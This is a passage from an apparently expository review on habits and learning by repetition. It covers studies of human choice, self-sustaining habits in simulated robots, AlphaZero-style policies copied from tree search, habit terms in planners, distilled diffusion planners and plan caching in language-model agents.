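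Questionnaires may be part of the problem. In *Theory-Based Habit Modeling for Enhancing Behavior Prediction*, Zhang, van Wissen and colleagues (2021) encouraged 40 people in one study and 79 in another to brush their teeth twice a day, and recorded their brushing for about three weeks with motion sensors on their toothbrushes. They calculated each person's habit strength with a repetition rule much like the one for H in the earlier sections, but with separate rates for growth and decay. In both studies, the calculated habit strength predicted later brushing better than people's own reports of their habits did. In the larger study, it also predicted brushing better than a simple count of past brushing.

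Outside the laboratory, how often people have repeated an action helps predict whether they will do it again. But repetition may not be the cause, because someone who brushes often to keep their teeth healthy will probably continue for the same reason.

### Repeated mistakes when memory is overloaded

Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, looked for learning by repetition in people's mistakes. Mistakes distinguish this from learning from reward especially clearly, because a reward-driven learner should become less likely to repeat a wrong answer, while a repetition learner should become more likely to repeat it.

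Collins analysed seven datasets with 594 participants, including children as young as eight and people with schizophrenia. In each block, participants learned which of three keys to press for each of several pictures. Each picture appeared 10 to 15 times. In six of the datasets, the feedback was always truthful. Each block had two to six pictures, and this number changed the load on working memory, the small store of information a person can actively hold in mind.

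Every picture had one correct key and two wrong ones. Each time a person pressed a wrong key, Collins counted how often they had already pressed that key for that picture, and how often they had pressed the other wrong key. Someone who learns from mistakes should mostly press the wrong key they have pressed less often before.

People were good at avoiding their earlier mistakes when there were few pictures. With six pictures, they no longer avoided them in four of the five datasets that tested that many. In two datasets, the mistakes people made late in a large block were those they had already made more often than the alternative mistake. People were still learning the correct answers, so random guessing cannot explain the pattern.

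### Working memory paired with a repetition learner

Collins explains these errors with two learners that share control. Working memory learns a correct answer at once and can use a wrong answer to avoid a key, but it forgets quickly and has limited room. Its share of control is

w = ρ × min(1, K/n)

where n is the number of pictures, K is the number working memory can hold, and ρ is the person's overall reliance on it. A slower learner controls the rest of the choice. After a person presses a key for a picture, the strength H of that pairing changes in the same direction whether the answer was right or wrong:

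H increases by α × (1 − H)

The probability of pressing each key is a weighted average of the two learners' probabilities for that key. An ordinary reward-driven learner would instead weaken the pairing after a wrong answer.

For example, suppose someone presses a wrong key the first time a picture appears. All three keys start with a strength of one third, α is 0.1, and working memory can hold three pictures without forgetting any. With Collins's setting for how decisively each learner chooses, the repetition learner alone would have a 73% chance of making the same mistake next time, compared with 18% for a reward-driven learner alone. The table shows the chances when each learner shares control with working memory, which always avoids the known mistake.

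| Chance of repeating the mistake | Two pictures | Six pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Working memory and a reward-driven learner | 0% | 9% |
| Working memory and a repetition learner | 0% | 36% |

With six pictures, working memory has half the control over which key the person presses. It makes repeating a mistake less likely, while the repetition learner makes it more likely, and the two effects nearly cancel out. The person therefore repeats the mistake about one time in three, close to the rate expected from pressing keys at random. If working memory also starts to fade, the person becomes more likely than chance to repeat the mistake. With the reward-driven pair, the person would still avoid it.

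The model with the repetition learner best fitted all six datasets with truthful feedback, as well as a seventh in which 34 people received misleading feedback on some trials. Collins tried many alternatives, including reward-driven learners that ignored wrong answers. These still predicted that people would avoid their mistakes, because working memory kept some influence even in large blocks. A general preference for keys that were correct for many pictures, as in the compression theory of the previous sections, could not explain the errors either.

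The best-fitting model differs slightly from pure repetition learning because it allows both learners to change more slowly after a wrong answer than after a right one. A wrong answer still strengthens the pairing, but possibly by less. This is close to the compromise mentioned earlier, in which repetition builds a habit faster when reward follows.

Collins also tested a model with three learners: working memory, repetition and reward. It fitted less well but could reproduce the pattern of errors. Working memory and ordinary learning from reward therefore cannot fully explain the data, but cached values may still make a small contribution.

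It is also unclear how closely this slower learner resembles a habit, because it formed within a few minutes and nobody tested it by devaluing an outcome. A person learning six pictures might remember pressing a key but not whether it was right. That would produce the same errors and still be learning from repetition, but the response need not be automatic.

### Why the repetition learner needs a partner

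To test how useful such a learner is, Collins simulated a choice between two options, one rewarded with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. On its own, the repetition learner performed at chance for every value of p, like the earlier agent with two levers and no goal-directed controller.

Collins then paired the repetition learner with a very simple working memory that stored only the last result from each option. When the two had equal control over choices, working memory chose the better option often enough for the repetition learner to come to prefer it. After 50 choices, the repetition learner's own preferences looked much like those of a reward-driven learner. The reward-driven controller had the same role in the simulation of mice.

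This similarity creates a problem for experiments with only two options. A person who avoids one option must choose the other, so repetition of good choices and learning from reward look almost the same. Collins's three-key task can separate them because it allows two different wrong choices.

The simulated rule would need a change to describe a lasting habit, because it never lowers the strength of an action, even when the agent chooses something else. Starting from zero, 40 choices of one option and 10 of the other give strengths of about 0.99 and 0.65. After 400 and 100 choices, both strengths are almost exactly 1 and the preference has disappeared. The rule in *Habits without values* avoids this by weakening actions the agent does not take.

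### Evidence for cached values and action sequences

Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, present evidence that people carry reward from one choice to the next in a way that repetition cannot explain. They used the two-step task, in which people first choose left or right, and each choice usually leads to its own coloured screen. A second choice on that screen earns points.

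Suppose pressing left usually leads to green and pressing right usually leads to yellow. A person presses left but this time reaches yellow, and wins a reward. A planner would press right next time, because right is more likely to lead to yellow, while a learner with cached values would press left again, because that press was followed by a reward. People typically show a mixture of the two patterns.

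Dezfouli and Balleine had offered another explanation. A person might choose "left, then left" as a single planned sequence and ignore the screen in between. If the only possible results are a win or no win, that person would learn that the sequence leads to winning and repeat it, as a learner with cached values would.

Morris and Cushman removed this ambiguity by giving each route its own final screen and a number of points that drifted between −5 and 5. A planner who used sequences could now see where the points had come from. In the first experiment, with 96 participants, the route still affected choices as planning predicts. But averaged over both kinds of route, people were also more likely to repeat their first choice after a better result. Planning alone would not produce this, with or without sequences.

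The second experiment, with 197 participants, simplified the test. Both first choices now had the same 20% chance of leading to a red screen, where the result did not depend on the second choice. A planner therefore could not use points won there to decide whether to press left or right next time. People were nevertheless more likely to repeat their first choice after a good result on the red screen than after a bad one, whereas a pure repetition learner would be equally likely to repeat it after either.

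After a good result, participants also tended to repeat both earlier choices as a sequence, and did so faster, even when the second choice appeared on a different screen. In the second experiment, they did this after the usual transitions but not after the red screen. People therefore seemed to use planning to select whole sequences, while cached values influenced their single choices.

The behavioural results were more consistent than the results from fitting computer models to them. In the first experiment, the model fits did not clearly show whether people used sequences at all. Morris and Cushman acknowledge that a planner with mistaken beliefs about the task could behave like a learner with cached values. They tried to reduce this problem in the second experiment by excluding 84 people who did not believe the instructions about the red screen.

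These results conflict with Collins's less than they seem to. The main test measured how the result of one trial affected the first choice on the next, and a working memory of "I pressed left and it went well" could produce that effect. The rewards also kept changing, which Nebe and colleagues argue discourages habits from forming. The experiments show that people's choices depend on past reward without proper planning, but not that an overtrained action persists because of its cached value.

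### Models of human learning discovered by AI

Researchers usually write these models by hand and test them on data, so they find only mechanisms they have already thought of. In *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search more widely. The language model repeatedly edited short programs, and the system kept those that best predicted people's and animals' choices. A second stage simplified the programs until a person could understand them. The researchers tested the programs on participants whose data the search had not used.

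In the human dataset, people repeatedly chose among four keys and received between 1 and 100 points each time. The discovered programs predicted these choices better than the best handwritten model did. The researchers found that they could replace the programs' seemingly gradual update of the chosen key's value with a much simpler step, in which the latest reward overwrites the old value. This is closer to Collins's working memory than to a cached value that builds up over many trials.

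Meanwhile, the values of the keys a person did not choose drifted toward the recent average reward. Suppose a key gives 80 points and then 30. Its value is now 30, and the 80 affects only the average, which makes the other keys more attractive. The latest reward should therefore encourage a person to repeat a choice, while earlier rewards should encourage a switch. Kasenberg and colleagues looked for this pattern in the data and found it.

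Two of the discovered programs also had an unusual form of perseveration, in which the tendency to repeat a key grew while the person kept choosing it but returned to zero as soon as they chose another. Standard models predict that people are more likely to return to a key after a longer run of choosing it. In the data, once runs were fairly long, people were less likely to return after longer ones.

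Kasenberg and colleagues describe their programs as hypotheses, not established mechanisms. They checked both predictions on the dataset that suggested them, and the reset appeared in only a minority of the programs. The task also rewarded people for keeping up with changing payoffs, so they had little reason to build a lasting habit.

If the reset is real, though, researchers can't treat perseveration alone as evidence of habit. Under the repetition rule in *Habits without values*, one different choice barely weakens a strong habit, so a tendency that disappears after one such choice must come from something else, such as a temporary decision to stay with one key. To find a habit in repeated choices, an experimenter would need to interrupt the run and check whether the person still tends to return to the old action.

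## Simulated robots that form habits without reward

Experimenters cannot stop people from caring about reward, but they can build a simulated robot that has no reward signal. In *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior*, Egbert and Barandiaran (2014) did this with a controller called the iterant deformable sensorimotor medium. Their robot is probably the purest artificial case of learning by repetition. It tends to repeat the movements it has made before in similar states, and it has no planner or cached values.

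Egbert and Barandiaran compare the controller to a grassy field where walkers wear a path, the path attracts more walkers, and the grass grows back wherever people stop walking.

### How the controller stores and repeats movements

The controller treats the robot's state at each moment as a point in a space with one dimension for each sensor and motor. A robot with one light sensor and one motor has a two-dimensional space. Sensor and motor values run from 0 to 1. As the robot moves, the controller records "nodes" along its path through this space. Each node stores a position p (the sensor and motor values at that moment), a velocity v (how fast each value was changing) and a weight w, which starts at 0.

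The controller adds a node only where few others are nearby. A new node has no influence for its first 10 time units, because otherwise the robot's latest movements would outweigh its older ones.

The effect of a node depends on how close the robot's current state is to it. If D is the distance between them, the closeness d is

d = 2 / (1 + exp(1000 × D²))

This equals 1 when the robot is exactly at the node, 0.15 at a distance of 0.05, and almost nothing at 0.1. In each unit of time,

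w changes by 10d − 1

A node therefore gains 9 per time unit while the robot is at it and loses 1 while the robot is far away. To keep a node from fading, the robot has to spend about a tenth of its time there.

The weight then sets the node's influence:

ω = 2 / (1 + exp(−0.0025 × w))

A new node has an influence of 1. Repeated visits raise this toward 2, and 1,000 time units without a visit reduce it to 0.15.

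To choose the next movement, the controller takes a weighted average over the nodes:

rate of change of the motors = Σ ω × d × (v + a) / Σ ω × d

It uses only the motor parts of v and a, because it cannot set the sensors directly. The term a is an attraction toward the node. If x is the robot's current state,

a = (p − x) − ((p − x)·v / |v|²) × v

This term is the arrow from the robot's state to the node, minus the part that points along the node's velocity. It pulls the robot sideways onto its old path without changing its speed along that path. Egbert and Barandiaran (2015) fixed a misprint in this term in *Corrigendum*; the misprint had not affected the simulations.

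Suppose two nodes lie exactly at the robot's current state, so that neither attracts it. One has a weight of 1,000 and recorded the motor value rising at 0.1 per time unit. The other has a weight of −1,000 and recorded it falling at the same rate. Their influences are 1.85 and 0.15, so the motor value rises at (0.185 − 0.015) / 2, or 0.085 per time unit. Because the result is an average, even a node whose weight has fallen very low determines the robot's motion if no other nodes are nearby.

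### Trained movements that continue after training

In the first experiment, a robot could move along a line past a light. For 20 time units, a training program drove it back and forth on one side of the light, for about one and a half cycles. The controller then took over, and the robot kept moving back and forth at about the same speed and distance from the light. At time 35, the researchers moved it back to its starting place, which put it in an unfamiliar state, but it quickly returned to the trained movement.

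The robot could also learn wider or narrower swings, but not every pattern. It could not learn to make wide swings for ten seconds and then narrow ones for ten seconds, because nothing in its sensors or motors would indicate when to switch.

A second experiment used a robot with two wheels and two light sensors. The researchers trained it for 100 time units with simple handwritten rules. Under one rule, each wheel slowed down as the sensor on its side received more light, so the robot turned toward the light. Another rule crossed these connections, so the robot turned away. A third made the robot wiggle as it approached the light.

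Every 50 time units, during and after training, the researchers moved the robot to a random place and gave it random motor speeds. The robots that had learned to approach the light still tended to approach it, with or without the wiggle, and the robot that had learned to avoid it still tended to stay away. Nodes lose most of their influence if they go unvisited for long enough, and these behaviours lasted longer than that, so the robots must have been maintaining the nodes by repeating the behaviours.

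Repetition therefore preserved a skill through many disturbances without reward. But the skill came from the training rules, and the controller kept a habit of avoiding the light as readily as a habit of approaching it.

### Habits that start from random movement

Egbert and Barandiaran tested the two-wheeled robot without a trainer by giving it 5,000 nodes from random walks through its sensor and motor space. They repeatedly placed it at a random position and let it run for 100 time units. By the last quarter of each run, the robot had settled into one of five kinds of path, which the researchers sorted by eye. One was a round-cornered square around the light.

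All five habits kept this robot within a certain range of distances from the light. Robots from other random starts stayed away from the light or had some habits of each kind. Some habits lasted indefinitely, while others ended themselves. One robot turned in tight loops that drifted toward the light until it reached a new region of its space, where other nodes began to control it.

A movement can last only if it keeps bringing the robot back to similar sensor readings, so these habits were not entirely random. They depended on the robot's body and surroundings. Egbert and Barandiaran (2022), in *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, tested this by giving the same controller different senses. In this newer version of the controller, nodes stop having an effect once their weight reaches zero, and the robot moves randomly in unfamiliar states, so it needs neither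 a trainer nor a starting set of nodes.

Each robot shared its arena with a moving source of light and sound. "Visual" robots had two sensors that responded most strongly when close to the source and facing it. "Auditory" robots had two sensors that responded to how fast the source was approaching or receding. Over 50 runs of each type, motor speeds were more alike among robots of the same type than between the two types (p = 0.01). One visual robot and one auditory robot both learned to circle the source, but their patterns of sensor and motor activity were clearly different.

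One visual robot also dropped a habit at around time 250 and took it up again at around time 1,250. In this version, a new node lasts only 200 time units without a visit, but spending 2.5 time units exactly at a node adds enough weight to keep it for about 1,000 more. The researchers chose to analyse runs that showed such varied behaviour, so it is unclear how common it is. Some robots quickly settled into a single habit for the whole run.

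The kind of random movement also affects which habits form. In *Different Forms of Random Motor Activity Scaffold the Formation of Different Habits*, Egbert and Zarco (2019) varied the settings of a simple robot's exploratory phase and obtained static, steadily changing and oscillating habits.

### Habits as patterns that maintain themselves

Egbert and Barandiaran argue that a habit includes its nodes, the repeated movement, and the features of the body and surroundings that make repetition possible. They compare a habit to the chemistry of a living cell, which keeps rebuilding the parts that carry it out. If something prevents the robot from making the movement for long enough, the nodes fade and the habit disappears.

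Staying away from a situation is therefore enough to end the robot's habit there, even if no new habit replaces it. Under the repetition rule in *Habits without values*, by contrast, an agent that stays away keeps its habit intact.

Habits can also affect one another. A robot that always avoids light never reaches the brightly lit states where some other habits could form. Egbert and Barandiaran accept that a habit may help or harm the agent. But they did not design their 2022 robots to solve any problem, and they judged a habit only by whether it persisted.

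Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese (2019), in *The Enactive Approach to Habits*, point out a weakness in that standard. If a habit is good when it maintains itself, then every lasting habit is good by its own standard, including an addiction. They instead consider all of a person's habits together, and define a bad habit as one that seriously harms the person's well-being by overriding other habits that the situation calls for.

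This definition is sensible, but it relies on a measure of well-being that repetition does not provide and the robot's controller could not calculate. Under the weight rule above, a robot sitting motionless beside a fixed light would strengthen its nodes at the fastest possible rate while doing nothing useful. Like the repetition controller that stayed at chance in the simulation of mice, the robot cannot distinguish better habits from worse ones.

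The simulations also give no evidence that these habits save computation. Before each movement, the controller compares the robot's state with every node, and Egbert and Barandiaran did not measure whether this takes less computation than planning or looking up cached values. The method may also scale poorly. A node gains weight only when the robot's state is within about 0.054 of it, a region that covers about 0.9% of a two-dimensional space but only 0.004% of a four-dimensional one. Egbert and Barandiaran acknowledge that returning to familiar states should be harder for robots with more sensors and motors, although regular surroundings may help.

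### Adding a goal

Ramírez-Vizcaya and Froese suggest in *Agents of Habit* that an artificial agent may need a self-sustaining network of habits to have common sense. Woolford and Egbert (2022), in *Goal Oriented Behavior With a Habit-Based Adaptive Sensorimotor Map Network*, took a step in this direction after critics objected that earlier models were too minimal. Their robot slides left and right beneath falling objects, which it detects with seven sensors, and must catch circles and avoid diamonds.

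The researchers had to add a good deal to the original idea. They divided the controller into five units, each with its own nodes, and let only one unit control the robot at a time. They also specified by hand which sensor readings would switch control between units. For example, one unit takes over when the robot catches an object and passes control back when the robot sees an object again.

The most important addition is a mark on each node that shows whether the movement succeeded. If the next unit completes its part of the sequence as expected, the controller marks the movements that led to it as reinforced. If the next unit fails, the controller marks both those movements and the failed unit's own movements as inhibited. When the controller later looks for a past movement to copy, it skips inhibited ones and chooses a similar reinforced one. If it finds nothing similar enough, the robot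 moves randomly.

Woolford and Egbert then arranged the environment so that mistakes would disrupt the sequence. A circle reappears 100 units above the robot if the robot catches it and 300 units above if it misses. For diamonds, the distances are reversed. The longer drop adds 12.5 to 16.7 seconds, but each of the controller's own units has only 8 seconds to finish before the controller starts searching for another to take over.

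The table shows the average results over 64 runs, each with at least 2,000 falls of each shape.

| | First 20 falls | Last 20 falls |
|---|---|---|
| Circles caught | 37% | 97% |
| Diamonds avoided | 76% | 99% |

The robots scored better at first on diamonds, which they were meant to avoid, because it is easy to miss an object by chance. Both scores passed 90% within 200 falls. When the researchers swapped the consequences for the two shapes, the robots learned to catch diamonds and avoid circles instead, but took longer to respond correctly to diamonds.

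By the definitions used here, this is reward-driven learning, because what happens after a movement determines whether the controller reinforces it. The reward is a completed sequence. The swapped task supports this reading, since the robots' behaviour depended on the consequences. Woolford and Egbert instead describe it as learning without an explicit reward. They accept that their mechanism does much the same job here as an external optimiser, but point out that it would still shape the robot's behaviour if nobody had set a task. But without the designed network and environment, there would be no reason to expect that behaviour to be useful.

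### When repetition works against reward

Adding reward does not guarantee that an agent will form good habits. In *Habits That Contradict Rewards*, Benureau, Boraud and Rougier (2017) simulated a brain circuit with two connections that could learn. One learned from reward, and the other was "Hebbian", meaning it grew stronger when the neurons at both ends were active together, whether or not reward followed.

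The model chose between option A, which gave a reward 70% of the time, and option B, which gave a reward 30% of the time. In each of the first 20 trials, only one option was available and the model had to take it. When 16 of these forced choices were B and 4 were A, the model chose B more often than A once both were available, on average over 100 runs.

Benureau and colleagues attribute this preference to the Hebbian connection, but the forced trials also gave the model little experience of A. After the same 20 trials, a simple reward-driven learner that started with values of zero and moved each value a tenth of the way toward the reward it received would have a value of about 0.24 for both options. A run with the Hebbian connection switched off would show how much of the preference came from repetition, but the paper does not report one. The researchers had begun testing monkeys on the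 same task by the time they published the model.

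## Agents whose fast policy copies a planner's past choices

A planner can supply good actions that repetition cannot find by itself. If an agent plans its moves and a second, faster policy learns to repeat them, the fast policy can later replace some of the planning or guide it. Engineers can count every step of a search, so in these agents they can measure fairly directly how much computation a habit saves. The habit reduces search, whereas Gershman's trade-off between reward and complexity concerns how much information about its situation an agent uses.

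### Training a policy on a search's visit counts

Two research groups independently developed the simplest version of this scheme. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and used it to play Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) introduced DeepMind's AlphaZero, which used nearly the same scheme to learn chess, shogi and Go.

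The planner in both is a Monte Carlo tree search, which runs many simulated games from the current position. Each simulation follows moves that have done well so far or that the search has rarely tried. It then adds a new position to the tree, estimates who would win from there, and updates the average result of every move on the path. The search therefore visits good moves more often, and in serious play the agent makes the most visited move.

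A neural network then learns to predict these visits from the position alone. If n(s,a) is the number of simulations that tried move a in position s, and n(s) is the total number of simulations, training reduces the loss

L = − Σ n(s,a)/n(s) × ln π(a|s)

where the sum runs over the legal moves and π(a|s) is the probability that the network gives to each. The loss is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the shares of visits.

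Suppose a search of 800 simulations, the number AlphaZero used in training, divides its visits among three moves as follows.

| Move | Visits | Share of visits | Network's probability | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 560 | 0.70 | 0.20 | +0.50 |
| B | 200 | 0.25 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| C | 40 | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.25 |

The loss is 1.36, and it would fall to 0.75 if the network matched the search exactly. The network applies a softmax to its move scores, so the loss falls fastest when each score changes in proportion to the last column. That column has the same form as the action prediction error, but uses the share of visits instead of the action taken.

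Suppose the agent plays A and loses the game. The loss L still pushes the network toward A, because L contains no reward. But AlphaZero's network has a second output, which estimates the value of a position and learns from the final result of each game. After enough defeats, that estimate falls, later searches visit A less, and the policy learns to choose A less often. Reward therefore affects the policy mainly through the search. It also has a minor indirect effect, because both outputs come from one network and training either one can alter the other.

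The policy itself learns by repetition, but it copies moves that the search has already compared by their expected results.

### How much search the copied policy replaces

Anthony and colleagues first tested whether a network could replace the search it copied. The search ran 10,000 simulations per move on a 9-by-9 board. They trained the network on 100,000 positions, then added three more batches of the same size. The network won 87 of 162 games against the full search while playing without search itself.

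Each move then takes one pass through the network instead of 10,000 simulations. But producing the training data took about 400,000 searches, so the network must replace at least that many before it reduces total computation. A game-playing program soon reaches that number, but an agent that rarely meets the same kind of problem may never reach it.

The network's playing strength also depends on what it copies. A network that learned only which move the search finally chose predicted that move about as well as one that learned the share of search visits each move received, with error rates of 47.0% and 47.7%. Yet the network trained on visit shares was 50 Elo points stronger, which corresponds to scoring about 57% against the other. Visit shares show when two moves are almost equally good, so training can focus on the choices that matter. The habit strengths in *Habits without values* lack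 this information because they record only the action taken.

The copied policy was even more useful as a guide. Anthony and colleagues added a bonus to each move's score in the search, equal to

100 × π(a|s) / (n(s,a) + 1)

The bonus draws the search toward moves the network rates highly, but shrinks as the search visits them and collects its own results. The guided search beat the plain one in 97% of games, although the network made each simulation take about twice as long. With twice as many simulations, the plain search won only 56% of games against its original version. In this case, consulting a habit improved play much more than spending the same time on extra planning.

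AlphaZero shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. Silver and colleagues report that it lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, then a leading chess program, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. The policy accounts for only part of this result, because AlphaZero's value estimates also guided the search.

Cached values may save as much computation as a copied policy. Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, trained a network only to estimate the value of positions, with no tree search during training and no policy to copy. To choose a move, the agent evaluates every position it could reach in one move and picks the best. This takes at most 7 network evaluations in Connect Four and 49 in Hex on a 7-by-7 board, while their strongest version of AlphaZero used 512.

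The value-only agent scored −0.09 against that version in Connect Four and +0.38 in Hex, on a scale from −1 (losing every game) to +1 (winning every game). It did less well in the larger games of Othello and 9-by-9 Go, where it was weaker than MiniZero, a program in the style of AlphaZero that ran 200 simulations per move. But MiniZero played better when its search used the value-only agent's values.

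Repetition is therefore not the only way to learn a fast policy from experience, and it may not be the best way in small games. AlphaZero used search in all of these matches, so they do not show how cached values compare with a copied policy that plays without search.

### When the copied policy is out of date

A learned policy that favors the wrong moves can waste most of a planner's search. In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) trained AlphaZero agents to cross an 8-by-8 grid with two walls. In one version, the first wall had a gap on the left and the second had a gap on the right. They then swapped the gaps without retraining the network. The planner had an accurate model of the new maze, but the standard AlphaZero agent did poorly even with a relatively large planning budget.

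The copied policy caused only part of the problem. Removing it from the search helped in some mazes where the researchers had moved one gap, but not when they had swapped both gaps. The network's value estimates were also out of date, so the search kept returning to squares that used to lead to the goal. Bumping into the new wall brought no penalty, and each wasted step reduced the expected reward by only 5%.

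Tamassia and Böhmer solved both swapped mazes with a small planning budget and the same old network. Their search ignored the copied policy and always followed the path with the highest estimated value. It also kept its tree from one step to the next and blocked any path that returned to a square it had already visited. Without the block on loops, the agent almost never reached the goal, which shows that outdated cached values can trap a planner even when it ignores an outdated habit.

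The best balance between earlier learning and new planning depends on how much the environment has changed. *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (2024) describes an agent that combines estimates from its earlier training with a fresh search. After small changes to gravity and mass in a simulated control task, the agent usually did best when it gave the old estimates more than half the weight. After large changes, it did better by relying on the search.

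### Adding a habit term to a tree search

AlphaZero's policy learns which move suits a position. Éltető and Dayan (2023), in *Habits of Mind*, tested a habit system that instead learns which action usually comes next in a plan. It ignores the current state and learns from every plan the search has produced, whether or not the plan worked.

The system predicts the next action from the actions before it. It combines predictions from contexts of different lengths, so it can use a long run of earlier actions where that helps and a shorter one otherwise. The search then gives each action the score

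w/n + c × √(ln N / n) + h × p(a | earlier actions in the plan)

Here n is the number of times the search has tried the action from this point, w is how many of those tries succeeded, and N is the number of tries of all actions from the same point. The second term steers the search toward rarely tried actions. The third is the habit term, which uses the predicted probability p. Éltető and Dayan set c to 1 and h to 5.

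That value of h makes habit very influential. Suppose the search has tried two actions four times each. Action A succeeded three times and has a habit probability of 0.1. Action B succeeded once and has a habit probability of 0.4. The scores are 1.97 for A and 2.97 for B, so the search tries B next even though A has succeeded more often.

If B kept succeeding a quarter of the time, the search would try it about 200 more times before returning to A. With the Hex program's shrinking bonus, the same probabilities would delay A by only about 11 tries. The habit term in Éltető and Dayan's formula does not shrink, so a misleading habit could use up a small search budget.

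The habit system also proposes "chunks" of several actions. It starts with a single action, appends the next predicted action as long as the prediction's confidence is high enough, and then adds the whole sequence to the search tree as one step. The search can still choose the first action alone. If it chooses the chunk, it skips the states in between and all their other branches, much as the practised action sequences in Dezfouli and Balleine's model run without evaluating each step.

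### Results on a building puzzle

Éltető and Dayan tested their planner on a simulated building puzzle in which the agent had to fill a target silhouette with blocks from a set of seven. The first block had to rest on the floor, and each later block had to touch one already in place. Every training silhouette required four blocks.

Some silhouettes had a recurring part. In one condition, this part consisted of two particular blocks that always appeared together in the same arrangement, and the agent had to place them in a fixed order. In another condition, the part had three blocks. The training set also included random silhouettes made only from the other blocks. The researchers balanced the two types of silhouette so that every block was equally common overall. A habit of using common blocks would therefore not help, and the agent had to learn which blocks followed which.

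The researchers compared four planners: a plain tree search, one with the habit term, one with chunks, and one with both. Each attempted 19 training puzzles with a budget of 50 nodes, where a node is one state added to the search tree. All four solved more than 94% of the puzzles. The habit system would also have learned from failed plans, but its planner produced very few, so the experiment does not show what happens when the habit system learns from a poor planner.

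The researchers then stopped the habit system from learning and cut the budget from 50 nodes to 12, 8, 5 and 1. On random silhouettes, all four planners got worse at a similar rate, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.73). On silhouettes with a recurring part, the habit term and the chunks each helped, and the planner with both handled the smaller budgets best. The differences were significant whether the recurring part had two blocks or three (p < 0.001 for each).

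Chunks helped because they shortened the plans. The plain search needed four steps to build a silhouette, while a search with a two-block chunk needed three and one with a three-block chunk needed two. When the budget was 12, 8 or 5 nodes, the gap between the planners also depended on how hard the puzzle was. This effect was clear when three blocks recurred (p < 0.001) but less clear when two did (p = 0.07).

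Another test used silhouettes with several correct solutions, only some of which placed the familiar blocks in the practised order. This time the researchers let each planner search until it found a solution. The planners that could use chunks tended to place the blocks in the practised order, and the one with both kinds of habit examined the fewest nodes. Habit therefore affected which solution a planner found, but not the solution's quality, because all the solutions in this test were equally good.

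Following a habit was never a disadvantage in these puzzles. The random silhouettes contained none of the blocks in the recurring part, so the practised sequence could not misdirect the search, and the practised order still worked in the puzzles with several solutions. A harder test would use silhouettes where the practised sequence fits at first but leads to a dead end. The budgets also count only nodes and leave out the work of running the habit system, so the reduction in total computation is smaller than the reduction in search.

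### Copying a diffusion planner

Some robot controllers plan with a diffusion model, which starts from random numbers and refines them over many steps into a sequence of future states. These planners perform well but can take more than a tenth of a second to choose one action. *Habitizing Diffusion Planning for Efficient and Effective Decision Making* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents Habi, which trains a small network to copy the planner's choices.

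During training, the original model generates a batch of candidate actions and picks the one it values most, a*. One part of Habi receives both the situation and a*, and converts them into a probability distribution over an internal code. A decoder then tries to recover a* from a sample of that code. Another part receives only the situation and learns to produce a similar distribution. Habi reduces the loss

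distance between the decoded action and a* + β × KL

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution made with knowledge of a* differs from the one made without it. For one number in the code, if both distributions have a spread of σ and their averages differ by d, KL is d² / (2σ²). Habi adjusts the weight β automatically during training.

After training, the agent no longer needs the original model. It uses the situation to produce a distribution over codes, draws five, and decodes each into a possible action. A critic then chooses one of these actions.

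The critic learns to reproduce the original model's estimates of how good each candidate action is, including the candidates that model rejected. These estimates are cached values, so the final choice depends on expected reward as well as on copying. Habi also differs from pure repetition learning in what it copies, because a* was the action with the highest estimated value.

Lu and colleagues tested Habi on standard simulated tasks. The table gives average scores, where higher is better, and speeds on a laptop processor.

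| Tasks | Model copied | Its score | Habi's score | Its decisions per second | Habi's decisions per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running | Diffusion policy | 90.5 | 89.2 | 197 | 1,330 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze | Diffusion policy | 80.5 | 80.3 | 199 | 908 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | Diffusion planner | 83.8 | 82.3 | 2.7 | 386 |
| Moving through a flat maze | Diffusion planner | 163.6 | 164.5 | 2.8 | 1,533 |

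Habi matched the model it copied to within about 2% in every group of tasks. It was roughly 140 times faster than the planner in the kitchen and 550 times faster in the flat maze. In the other two groups, it was only five to seven times faster. It copied a diffusion policy in those groups, which generates the next action without planning a sequence, so those results are weak evidence of how much planning a habit can replace.

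Without the critic, the average score fell by about 2% in three of the groups and by 18.5% in the four-legged robot's mazes. Nearly all of that larger fall came from one maze, where the score dropped from 65.2 to 3.8. In the other three mazes, Habi did slightly better without the critic, averaging 86.0 instead of 85.3. The critic seems mainly to prevent occasional serious failures of the copied policy.

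When the critic chose among 100 candidate actions instead of five, the average in those mazes fell from 80.3 to 72.9. The critic's estimates contain errors, so having more candidates increases the chance that it will overrate a bad action.

Lu and colleagues also tried a simpler method, training a network to imitate the original model directly. Habi without its critic had a higher average than this network in all four groups of tasks, but scored lower on 5 of the 18 individual tasks. In the maze where it scored 3.8, direct imitation scored 72.0. The way Habi encodes actions helps on average, but not reliably. The tasks stayed the same after training, so these experiments do not show whether the copied policy could adapt to a new goal.

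### Stored plans in language-model agents

An agent built on a language model usually calls the model before every action, even for a job it has done many times. Several recent systems make fewer of these calls by storing plans or sequences of actions. They differ in whether they select what to keep by success or by frequency.

*Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves a plan for reuse only if the agent completes the task correctly. One success is enough, so the agent does not need to repeat the plan first. The system removes names, numbers and other details from the plan and stores the rest as a template under a keyword such as "mean calculation". If a later request has the same keyword, a small, cheap model adapts the template. Otherwise, a large model makes a new plan.

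Across its tests, the system cut costs by 50% and waiting time by 27% on average, while keeping about 97% of the accuracy achieved when the large model made every plan. With another agent, on a benchmark of varied research tasks, the cost fell from $69.02 to $16.27 and accuracy fell only from 37.6% to 37.0%. These tests used GPT-4o, now an old model, as the large model, so the savings may differ with current models.

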